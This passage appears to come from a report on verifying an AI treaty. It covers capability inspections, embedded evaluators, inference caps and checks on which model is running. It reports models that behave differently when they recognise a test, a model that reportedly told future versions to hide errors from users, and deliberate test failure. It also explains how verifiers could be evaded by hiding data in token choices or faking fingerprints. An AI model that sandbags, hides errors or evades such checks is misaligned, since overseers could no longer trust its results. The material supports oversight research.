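The inspectors would then test the model without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and usually add filters that screen questions and answers. A thief who has the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing, so a test of ability has to measure the model without either protection. A second test with the safeguards on would show what an ordinary customer could get from the service. A treaty might need that result too, because the rules Baker and colleagues consider include required safeguards for widely used models.

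In this example, the inspectors draw 400 tasks at random from a larger secret pool and allow ten attempts at each, with up to a million tokens per attempt. If every attempt uses its full allowance, the model produces 4 billion tokens. Generating them with the trillion-weight model from the earlier examples takes 8 × 10²¹ operations, or about nine days on 100 H100s running at a tenth of their top speed. The trusted cluster would therefore need far more than the 16 chips that hold one copy of the model.

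Software could run and score the tasks by fixed rules, but its developers would have to anticipate every kind of model it might test. Human inspectors can design new tests as they learn more, though each intermediate result they see may reveal something about the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do this work, since an operator can wipe an agent's memory afterwards, but they think it is unclear when agents will be reliable enough.

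A single visit would not be enough. Baker and colleagues mention retesting at regular intervals of training computation or of performance on standard tests. In the earlier distillation example, a developer adapted a smaller model in under two days on 100 chips, a fraction of the time this inspection takes. The verifier could ask for a retest whenever the hash of the weights changed. But new tools and longer time limits can raise a model's ability without changing its weights, so inspectors would also need to return on a schedule.

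### Scores that depend on the setup

A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it each task, carries out its actions and manages its memory. For example, a model might complete 60% of the tasks in the standard harness that inspectors use for every state, but 97% in a harness that its owner built to manage its memory better.

If the treaty set its limit at 80%, the same model would comply with one harness and violate the limit with the other. Chance would matter much less than the choice of harness. For a model that completes about half of 400 tasks, random variation gives a margin of about five percentage points either way, while scores from the two harnesses differ by 37 points.

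The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. The 92% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked and can tolerate failed attempts.

Using a standard harness treats all states alike, but it may underestimate a model whose owner has better tools. Inspectors could also test the model in its owner's harness and then spend a fixed period trying to improve the result. A treaty meant to limit danger would count the highest of these scores. That score is still a lower bound on what the model can do, because the owner can keep its best tools out of the inspection and someone may later invent better ones.

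### Models that recognize a test

A low score may also mean that the model did not show what it can do. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, cites joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of being evaluated affected their behavior. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has also published findings that its model GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors from users.

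Neither finding shows that a model deliberately failed a test of dangerous ability, but a treaty would have to account for that possibility. Suppose a model can complete 60% of the intrusion tasks but recognizes a quarter of those as tests and deliberately fails them. Its score falls to 45%, below the 50% limit. Inspectors could correct for this only if they knew how often the model recognized tests, and a rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor.

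The owner could also train a model to do badly on inspectors' tests. Inspectors can respond by making the test tasks resemble ordinary work. They can also briefly train a copy of the model on solved examples, since a model that already has a skill may need far fewer examples than one that has to learn it. Another option is to test versions saved during training. If a skill grew steadily and then disappeared from the final version, the developer would need to explain why, although it may have removed the skill to make the model safer.

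None of these methods helps if the owner submits a weaker model than the one it uses. They also require much more access than testing the finished model does, including records of how the developer made the model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators this sort of access permanently. As the analyst Poe Zhao described the plan to The Indian Express, the evaluators would work inside a company with an employee's access and follow its training runs. Agreed checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access at his company.

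Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the withheld material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

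In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce, a research nonprofit, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyze models during training (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

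The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavorable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the program does not meet Altman's promise.

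These evaluators can watch a model develop over months, which gives them a better chance of noticing that it has hidden an ability. However, the companies chose which evaluators to invite and negotiated the terms. If Anthropic withholds its model's architecture from a friendly American nonprofit, it is unlikely to show more to inspectors from China. The Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's models, which suggests that rivals can at least consider the idea. But unlike two rival states, those companies answer to the same government and courts.

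### What governments can already demand

China has more legal power over AI developers than the United States does, but that power falls short of continuous inspection. A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. Zhao told The Indian Express that the current rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. China's newer safety framework asks developers to check safety during training and mentions models that deceive evaluators, but it is guidance rather than law.

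The duties depend on a model serving the public, so they might not cover one that an army or a company used only internally. A rival would most want to inspect those internal uses. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that China could easily adapt its review of AI content before deployment to safety. That would provide an administrative process, but a foreign government would still have to believe the results.

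There is also a shortage of people who can do the testing. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China divides oversight among several agencies. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of their article, adds that some agencies lack technical capacity, while many of the best experts work at institutes that cannot compel companies to open their models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that, in June 2025, China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes did not appear to be set up to test advanced models itself.

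American law gives inspectors less support. No federal rule specifically requires AI companies to report dangerous abilities, and the main federal testing agency has $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Lee and Hedlin. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement with leading companies, seems to leave most testing to the companies. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

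The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out treaty inspections in China alongside Chinese nuclear authorities, and *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* suggests this arrangement as a precedent for AI. But nuclear inspectors mostly account for material they can measure, while a model's score on a test depends on how the tester asks the questions.

### When a score proves a violation

Suppose two models each complete 70% of the intrusion tasks. One state trained its model in a declared and approved run, and the other stole its model. Both states have broken a treaty that caps performance on these tasks at 50%. But if the treaty bans only stolen or unapproved models, no one can tell from the scores which state broke it. Nor can the scores be used to check compliance with Daley's proposal, which only requires states to declare large training runs.

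A surprising score can still give inspectors a reason to investigate, for example if a state has declared no training run above 10²⁴ operations but its model performs like those that took 10²⁶. The state might have used better training methods or adapted another developer's openly published model. It might also have stolen a model or distilled one, but the score could not confirm either.

High scores are usually stronger evidence than low ones because a model can hide a skill more easily than it can fake one. The main exception is when test tasks and their answers have leaked into the training data, since the model may then repeat solutions it could not have worked out. Inspectors would therefore need a supply of new tasks, and a state whose model exceeded the limit would probably demand a second test on fresh ones.

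A limit on what models can do would also become harder to enforce over time. As chips improve and developers find more efficient methods, thousands of smaller chip owners may gain access to abilities that only a few companies' models have today. Baker and colleagues doubt that states could prevent any specific ability indefinitely. They see verification more as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defenses before they spread. A treaty would need a procedure for revising its limits, and each revision would renew the debate over what counts as dangerous.

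### What test questions give away

A good test of whether a model could help build a weapon may need questions that only weapons experts can write. The questions would reveal which problems those experts consider difficult, and the answer key could be a state secret. If American inspectors brought such a test to a Chinese data center, they would risk spreading the knowledge they wanted to contain. They could instead test the model on published science or harmless tasks that need similar skills, but they would then have to assume that success on those tests predicts success on weapons tasks.

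The verifier has another reason to hide the questions, since a prover that knew them could train its model to fail them. But the prover may suspect that hidden questions are designed to extract its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to pass or fail and using a program that lets the verifier question the model but not read its weights.

The amount of output an inspector takes home matters because they could use full transcripts for distillation. A pass or fail is one bit, and the number of tasks completed out of 400 takes fewer than nine bits. The full record of the example inspection is 4 billion tokens, two fifths of the 10 billion that were enough to adapt an existing model in the earlier example. The two states would have to delete the transcripts or store them under joint control so that a later inspection could settle a dispute about the score. A hash would show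 that nobody had altered the stored transcripts.

Secrecy conflicts with Dong's call for third parties to run tests that others can repeat. Baker and colleagues think states might publish some details of the checks so that experts can look for faults, and keep other details confidential so that a prover cannot prepare for everything. For a weapons test, the two states could publish the harness, the scoring method and some sample tasks, but keep secret the tasks that decide the result.

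### Combining capability tests with provenance checks

A provenance check tries to establish where a model came from. It may compare the hash of the model's weights with a list of approved models or look for signs that the model was derived from another.

| | Capability test | Provenance check |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The weights, or unrestricted use with safeguards off | The weights or their hash, or a sample of answers |
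| Other material | Secret tasks, a scoring method and an agreed harness | An approved-model list, or the original model for comparison |
| Whose help the inspectors need | The prover's | The prover's and, in cases of theft or distillation, usually that of the original's owner |
| What a positive result can prove | A breach of a limit on ability | A breach of an approved-model list or of a ban on copying |

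An approved-model list needs both testing and hash comparison. Someone has to test each model before it goes on the list, and a matching hash then shows that the weights have not changed. Comparing hashes takes minutes rather than nine days, so inspectors could do it at every visit and repeat the full test only when new tools or methods cast doubt on the old result.

If a model's hash matches nothing on the list, a capability test can show how urgent the case is, since the file could be a student's experiment or a system that can attack power grids. The model's origin matters when the states decide what to do next. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that criminals can easily misuse. Its history may show whether someone removed the safeguards or they never worked, and the two faults need different remedies. If the model was stolen, its original owner also needs to know that the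 weights have leaked, because shutting down one copy doesn't remove the others.

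## Capping how much inference a country can run

If inspectors can't tell which model a data center is running, a treaty could instead set an inference capacity cap, which would limit the computing power that each state may own or use for running any model. A state that had stolen a one-terabyte model could run one copy of it on 16 H100s, or a million copies on 16 million H100s. The cap would neither prevent nor reveal the theft, but it would limit how many copies the state could run.

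Inference has also become an input to AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents (models that work through long tasks with little supervision) were running at once on its main internal research platform. A state that obeyed a limit on training could use agents like these to find more efficient training methods, then train a better model within the limit. A cap on inference could slow that research even if inspectors never learned what the agents were doing.

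### What existing proposals would limit

Most proposals that mention a compute cap are about training. The main provision of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, was a ban on developing AI systems with more than a set amount of computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight later proposals and lists no national total for inference among their thresholds.

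Two of the eight do set ceilings on processing speed, which could restrict inference as well as training. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit more than 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s, and require a license above 10¹⁷. Both of Aguirre's limits are ten times higher. Neither ceiling makes sense as a national total, since Google alone had about 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. If the ceilings apply to each installation, a country could run more inference and still comply by building more installations.

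MIRI's draft treaty would cap chip production and monitor groups of more than 16 H100s, but it doesn't limit total inference. Besides limiting the connections between chips, Article VII lets inspectors restrict the rate at which chips calculate or read their memory (If Anyone Builds It). An agency with that power could enforce an inference cap if the parties agreed on one. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on MIRI's draft, would leave inference on existing models free on the grounds that they aren't catastrophically dangerous. Monitoring would begin only if someone created a model that dangerous. By then, states might own many more chips, and enforcing a cap would require taking some out of use.

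Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, comes closer to a cap. It lets companies keep using existing models but limits how fast the world adds new computing power and robots. Governments auction permits for the new capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens, according to Buteau's summary in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a variant he calls Plan A*, which would rely mainly on heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power. He thinks these restrictions could gain 15 to 30 years on their own, but he gives no calculation.

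### Chips, megawatts, tokens or a ratio

The choice of unit affects both how inspectors would check the cap and which country would do better under it.

| Unit | How inspectors would measure it | Who gains from equal limits | What weakens it over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | Count chips and convert each type by an agreed formula | The state whose chips are strongest in whatever the formula leaves out | More efficient software and models |
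| Megawatts | Read electricity meters at declared sites | The state with the most efficient chips | Better chips and software |
| Tokens | Count traffic at network taps | The state with the most capable models | Each token becomes more useful |
| Ratio between states | Measure both sides in one of the other units | The state that would otherwise have fallen further behind | Efficiency improves faster on one side |

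Chips are the easiest to check because inspectors can count them without learning what they run. The United Nations report lists the amount of computing, and how it is split between training and inference, among the things that states can verify now or in the near future. But the methods for separating training from inference still need a good deal of testing. A cap on all AI chips would avoid that problem, but it would have to limit how many chips states own, because chips can't yet meter their own work reliably enough for a treaty, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

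Converting chips into H100-equivalents is harder than counting them. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, describes an order by three Chinese firms for more than 1.3 million H20s, which are Nvidia chips optimized for inference. By Nvidia's specifications, an H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic per second as an H100 but reads its memory about 20% faster, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip generates text. The order would count as about 195,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic and more than 1.5 million by memory speed. A treaty that counted only arithmetic would give states an incentive to buy chips like the H20.

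Measures of computing power also depend on the precision of the arithmetic. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China would, depending on whether the count uses the newest Nvidia chips' speed at 8 bits or at 4 bits.

A cap set in megawatts needs no conversion formula. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a million H100s need about 1,400 megawatts. Inspectors could check power use from electricity meters, but a meter can't show whether the power went to AI. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories also draw large amounts of power around the clock. If both countries had the same cap, it would favor the United States as long as American companies had chips that did more work per watt. China could not make up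 the difference by building power stations, because the cap would limit how much power it could use.

A cap on tokens comes closest to tracking what people get from a model, and the network taps in Cankaya's design could count them. But developers split text into tokens differently, and one token from a trillion-weight model takes a hundred times as much computing as one from a model with 10 billion weights. A token cap would therefore encourage states to use their largest models. It would also require taps at every declared site, whereas a chip cap needs only an inventory of chips.

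### A ratio already in American law

In January 2026, the United States adopted an export rule that limited sales of certain AI chips to China to half the number sold at home. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumed that 85% went to American customers, which would let China buy up to 850,000. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that China could buy just under a million, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

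The rule limits only new purchases of foreign chips, so China can add chips it makes itself. A count of chips can also mislead, because chips differ in memory. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so eight of them can hold a one-terabyte model that needs 16 H100s. The 850,000 H200s could hold about 106,000 copies of that model, twice as many as the same number of H100s.

A treaty ratio would have to cover everything each side owns. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, with 1.12 million attributed to China. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). If it also has 75% of the chips, it has about 15 million. A ratio of two to one would let China hold 7.5 million, nearly seven times its current number, without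 the United States giving up any. An equal cap of one million would require China to give up about a tenth of its chips and the United States more than nine tenths.

### Converting a cap into tokens

The Google figures from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, 480 trillion tokens a month on about 3 million H100-equivalents, also give a rough idea of how much inference a chip cap would allow. A 30-day month has 2.592 million seconds:

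- 480 trillion ÷ 2.592 million = about 185 million tokens per second
- 185 million ÷ 3 million chips = about 62 tokens per second per chip

If each H100-equivalent generates 62 tokens per second, a cap of one million would allow about 5.3 trillion tokens a day. Shared equally, that is about 3,800 tokens a day for each person in China or 16,000 for each person in the United States.

This is only a rough average. Google announced the token total in May 2025, months before the date of the chip estimate, and some of its chips were training models or idle. If only half of them were serving models, each of those chips handled about 124 tokens per second. The total also covers both large and small models, and includes both the text users sent and the text models wrote. Still, the average is close to the 50 tokens per second that the earlier rule of thumb gives for a trillion-weight model on an H100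 running at a tenth of its top speed.

If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents processed 50 tokens per second without a break, together they would use about 130 billion tokens a day. That is 2.4% of the sample cap, or about 24,000 chips. The state in the earlier example, which ran a stolen model at 10 billion tokens a day, would need only 0.2% of the cap.

A cap of this size would stop a state from running tens of millions of agents at once, but it would do little to stop a team of hackers or to keep a research program from growing as large as Anthropic's. A government could still run anything smaller by serving its own projects first and leaving less for everyone else. A cap low enough to restrict a single laboratory would leave almost nothing for ordinary customers.

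A lower cap would also make hidden chips more valuable. An undeclared site with 100,000 chips would add 1% to a side's total if each side may have 10 million chips, but 10% if each may have one million.

### Cheaper tokens and growing demand

Developers keep finding ways to produce a token with less computing. They train smaller models to match larger ones, use only part of a model for each token, and keep chips busier. The table shows what would happen to the sample cap if the computing needed per token halved every year, a rate assumed for illustration.

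| Years after signing | Tokens a day from one million H100-equivalents | Chips that would keep the limit at 5.3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 trillion | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 10.7 trillion | 500,000 |
| 2 | 21 trillion | 250,000 |
| 3 | 43 trillion | 125,000 |

Measuring the cap in H100-equivalents corrects for better chips but not for better software, so the parties would have to retire seven eighths of their permitted chips within three years to hold the number of tokens steady. A cap on the raw number of chips would weaken even faster, because each new generation does more work.

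A thief with one fixed set of weights would benefit more slowly than the table suggests, because each token still takes two operations per weight in use. But the thief would get much of the gain by keeping the chips busier or distilling the stolen model into a smaller one.

Commercial demand has so far grown faster than efficiency, or companies would not be buying so many more chips. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan said that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. After the four companies reported first-quarter earnings, Tom's Hardware put their plans at about $725 billion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years. These budgets also pay for chips that train models and for ordinary cloud services, so they don't measure inference alone. Inference took up most AI computing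 according to the 2024 estimate mentioned earlier, but its share may have changed since.

The two trends would affect users under the same cap differently. If businesses wanted four times as many tokens each year while the computing needed per token halved annually, they would need twice as many chips each year and would soon reach the cap. A military team that needed a steady 10 billion tokens a day would need half as many chips each year. Over time, a fixed cap would harm the economy more and restrain a small user of a stolen model less.

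### Objections and possible answers

The most obvious objection to a cap is that it would sacrifice commercial value. Fist and colleagues count broad bans on new data centers among the poorly reasoned policies they hope to avoid. A cap would also be hard to impose in the United States, where private companies own the data centers and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticizes Plan A for treating the country as something a president could simply reorganize.

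The parties could leave headroom by setting the cap well above current use. If the need for chips doubled every year, a cap at twice the current level would start to restrict companies after one year, and a cap at ten times that level after a little over three. Until then, the cap would not restrict a thief either. Headroom would make the treaty easier to sign but delay most of the benefit.

Letting companies buy and sell permits could reduce the cost of the limit, because the available chips would go to whoever valued them most. Plan A would use a similar scheme for consumer chips if production were on track to reach about twice current levels (Astral Codex Ten). However, trading doesn't favor harmless uses, because an army can outbid a hospital. Trade between the two rivals would also let one buy up the other's allowance, so they would probably allow it only between companies in the same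 country.

Armed forces would almost certainly ask for an exemption. MIRI's draft already lets inspectors treat sites differently according to how sensitive they are for national security. But a stolen model would be most likely to run at those sensitive sites, so a full exemption would defeat the cap. A cap on chips, unlike one on tokens, would allow a compromise in which inspectors could count the chips delivered to a military site, or check a declared number against supply records, without seeing what the chips run.

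China would object to any cap that preserved America's lead, and many Americans would object to one that didn't. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead, and describes chips as the most important ingredient in developing AI. A treaty could let both sides' chip stocks grow at the same rate from their current levels, much as Plan A has the two sides raise the limit on AI capabilities together. But if stocks of 15 million and 1.12 million chips both doubled, the gap would grow from about 14 million to 28 million. Unequal growth rates would be worse for the slower side. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, two economies start at the same size and grow by 150% and 100% a year, and after ten years the faster-growing one is about nine times as large as the other.

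A state could also get around a national cap by using data centers abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration withdrew in 2025, faced a related problem. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), the framework capped exports of computing power to a middle tier of countries and required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their own computing power in the United States. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called it impractical to keep all AI infrastructure on American soil, given how fast demand was growing.

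A treaty would need to specify whether a chip counts against the country where it is located, its owner's country or its user's country. Under Plan A, the United States might build data centers in Mongolia and China might build them in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without starting a world war if the agreement failed (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). Counting by owner would handle that case but miss chips a country rents from abroad, while counting by user would require cloud companies to report their customers. Host countries would have to cooperate either way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests they might do so because joining would give them access to the chips they need for large-scale inference.

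Some of these burdens would shrink if the treaty capped only the largest clusters. Plan A estimates that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centers that states could declare, so inspectors could leave small companies and universities alone. But a limit on the size of each cluster wouldn't limit the country's total. A site that stayed within Miotti and colleagues' ceiling of about 10,000 H100s could still hold 625 copies of the one-terabyte model, and a hundred such sites could hold 62,500. To cap inference, the treaty would have to limit the combined capacity of all the country's large sites.

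*5 Plan A Scenarios* would replace limits on computing with limits on capabilities, and put outside evaluators in every laboratory that could exceed them. Capability limits would be more precise where inspectors have access to the model. The case for a cap on computing is strongest without that access, because a state that has hidden a stolen model won't submit it for testing.

### The limits on Iran's centrifuges

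The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a useful precedent because it capped centrifuges, which have both civilian and military uses. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, and for ten years the agreement allowed it to enrich uranium with only 5,060, all of the oldest type. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the level a bomb needs, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Inspectors monitored the surplus centrifuges in storage.

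The negotiators chose these numbers to give other countries time to respond if Iran broke the agreement. The American government estimated that Iran could previously have produced enough material for one bomb in two or three months, and that the limits would stretch this to about a year. Because newer centrifuges enrich faster, the negotiators restricted the type of centrifuge as well as the number.

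An inference cap would give much less warning of a violation than the Iran nuclear deal's cap on centrifuges. Iran would have had to reinstall centrifuges and run them for months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but a state could switch a declared data center from serving customers to running a stolen model in about the time it takes to load the weights. Enriched uranium also accumulates, so inspectors can weigh it and measure its enrichment level. Inference leaves no stockpile to measure, and inspectors couldn't tell from a chip whether its last output helped a programmer or a military hacker.

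The commercial stakes and the politics also differ. Iran's only nuclear power station ran on Russian fuel, so Iran could give up most of its centrifuges without losing electricity, and it received sanctions relief in return. Under an inference cap, the United States and China would each restrict a large and growing industry, and neither could offer the other a comparable reward.

The Iran nuclear agreement took effect in January 2016, and the United States withdrew in May 2018. Astral Codex Ten cites how briefly it lasted as a reason to design an AI agreement that achieves its aims quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends limits that last for a fixed period, during which a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing them. A cap on the number of chips would also need to tighten on a schedule. If the computing needed per token halved every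 year, a cap that stayed fixed for ten years, like Iran's limit of 5,060 centrifuges, would allow about a thousand times as many tokens at the end as at the beginning.

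## Whether inspectors can tell which model is running

Inspectors need to know which model is running to enforce an approved-model list, but not to enforce a cap on inference that applies to every model. The most direct check is to replay a request and compare the answers, but an honest data center often fails it because the same model can answer the same request in different ways. Researchers disagree about whether engineers can remove this variation or verifiers will have to allow for it. A cheater can exploit any mismatch that verifiers allow.

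### Why the same model gives different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step, the model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and sampling software picks one partly at random, often by adding a random number to each score and taking the highest total. Suppose a model scores "blue" at 5.0 and "gray" at 4.8, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.6. The totals are 5.3 and 5.4, so the software picks "gray". The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that software expands into a fixed sequence. If the prover records the seed, the verifier can generate the same numbers and should get "gray" again.

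The rest of the variation comes from rounding. Chips store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In a common 32-bit format, a chip that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0, because it rounds 100,000,001 down. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. The order of the additions inside a model depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the chip is handling at once). In models that use only some of their weights for each token, other requests in the batch can also affect which weights a token uses.

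These errors are tiny and change the result only when two tokens are almost tied. But one changed token can change the rest of the answer, because the model chooses each new token based on the ones before it. The AI company Thinking Machines sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers.

### Comparing tokens with the declared weights

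*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that allows for rounding errors. The verifier feeds the recorded request and answer into the declared model in one pass, instead of generating a new answer, and gets the model's scores at every position. This stops one mismatch from affecting the rest of the comparison, and chips process text this way three to five times faster than they generate it.

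The verifier then adds the random numbers generated from the recorded seed and checks whether the token with the highest total matches the recorded one. The position scores zero if they match and otherwise scores the gap between their totals, which would be 0.1 if the record in the example said "blue". The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

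The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights and collected about a million tokens for each setup. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched. They then changed the setup, for example by using the wrong seed, compressing the weights to 4 bits each, compressing the model's stored data about the conversation to 8 bits, or slightly raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The table gives the results for the hardest model, Qwen3-30B, with honest runs from two types of chip. Each figure is the chance that the test gives a higher score to a changed batch than to an honest one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

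| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit conversation data | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.9% | 98% | 83% | 53% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 92% | 56% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% | 62% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 77% |

The weak result for temperature matters little for an approved-model list, because changing the temperature does not change the weights. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the prover, the test detected even a temperature change within a few thousand tokens. Mixed equipment makes detection harder because honest runs also differ more. One honest software package produced gaps about as large as those from 8-bit compression, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. Two states would have to agree on which software counts as honest.

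The experiments did not include a different model or a lightly fine-tuned copy, which is a model adjusted with a short extra training run. A different model should be easier to detect than a compressed copy because its scores differ more. A lightly fine-tuned copy could be harder to detect, especially if it behaves differently on only a few subjects.

Averaging also hides rare substitutions. If one answer in 1,000 comes from a stolen model, the average barely changes, so the verifier has to judge each answer separately. According to the table, 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights reliably, but many answers are shorter. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a verifier judging 3,200 answers a day would wrongly flag about 32 of them.

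### Fingerprints from inside the model

Tokens are weak evidence because a slightly altered model usually produces the same ones. The model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates to produce each token, contain much more information. A 2025 method called TOPLOC records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. The verifier runs the declared model on the same text and checks whether its activations match the recorded ones.

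Karvonen and colleagues propose a smaller fingerprint. Both sides use an agreed set of random numbers to compress thousands of activations into a few values, which they then compare. This method detected 4-bit weights from two tokens instead of 300. To detect 8-bit conversation data with equal accuracy on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it needed about 0.3 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 0.6. When Qwen3-30B ran on one type of chip and the verifier used another, the new method needed about 7 bytes per token and TOPLOC about 32.

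A matching fingerprint shows only that the declared model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. The token test is stronger evidence that the model wrote the text because, given the seed, the model could have written very little else. Faking a fingerprint takes at least as much computing as running the declared model, so a company would save no money by substituting a cheaper model and faking its fingerprints, but a state hiding a stolen model might fake them anyway.

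### What outsiders can learn

Outside auditors can compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model without seeing inside the data center. In Model Equality Testing, an early method from 2024, the auditor sends the same prompts to both and measures how much the answers overlap, character by character or token by token. If the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, the service is probably running something else.

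A later method, the rank-based uniformity test, compares one answer from the service with typically 100 from the trusted copy for each prompt. If the models are the same, the service's answer should be equally likely to take any rank among the copy's answers. Its developers reported that the test could not reliably distinguish a model compressed to 8 bits from the original. Such tests could also miss light fine-tuning if none of the prompts touched on what had changed.

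These methods compare overall patterns, which many different sets of answers could match. Karvonen and colleagues found that a simple change of settings reduced a related statistical test's performance to near chance, while their own test, which uses the seed, still worked.

In November 2025, they also checked five companies that served the same openly published Llama model. They switched off random sampling, so they didn't need seeds, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each company. The results for Groq and Silicon Flow were consistent with what those companies advertised. The results for Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format, which probably explained much of the difference, so the mismatch didn't prove that either company had changed the weights.

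Each of these methods also needs a trusted copy of the model, which a rival state may refuse to give a treaty verifier. Checking only the public service would miss private uses, as it would with capability tests.

### Hidden data in ordinary answers

If the verifier would accept either of two tokens at some position, the prover can hide one bit in its choice between them. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculate how much data an attacker who controlled a company's server could hide this way. The limit is log₂ *n* bits at a position with *n* acceptable tokens. In their experiments, rounding left more than one acceptable token at about 2% of positions. If each of those positions had two acceptable tokens, the attacker could hide at most 0.02 bits per token on average.

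In practice, the limit is higher because honest runs sometimes produce tokens that are very unlikely according to the test. The researchers therefore sort tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous, based on the test score and on how highly the model ranked the token before the random numbers were applied. They tried this on four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts. For Qwen3-30B, they cut the possible leak to under 0.5% of the maximum. A free choice from that model's 152,000 tokens carries about 17 bits, so just under 0.1 bits per token could still leak.

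The paper gives two false-alarm rates for this result, under 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. If a verifier replayed 3,200 answers of 500 tokens each, the lower rate would mean about 160 false alarms and the higher rate up to 16,000.

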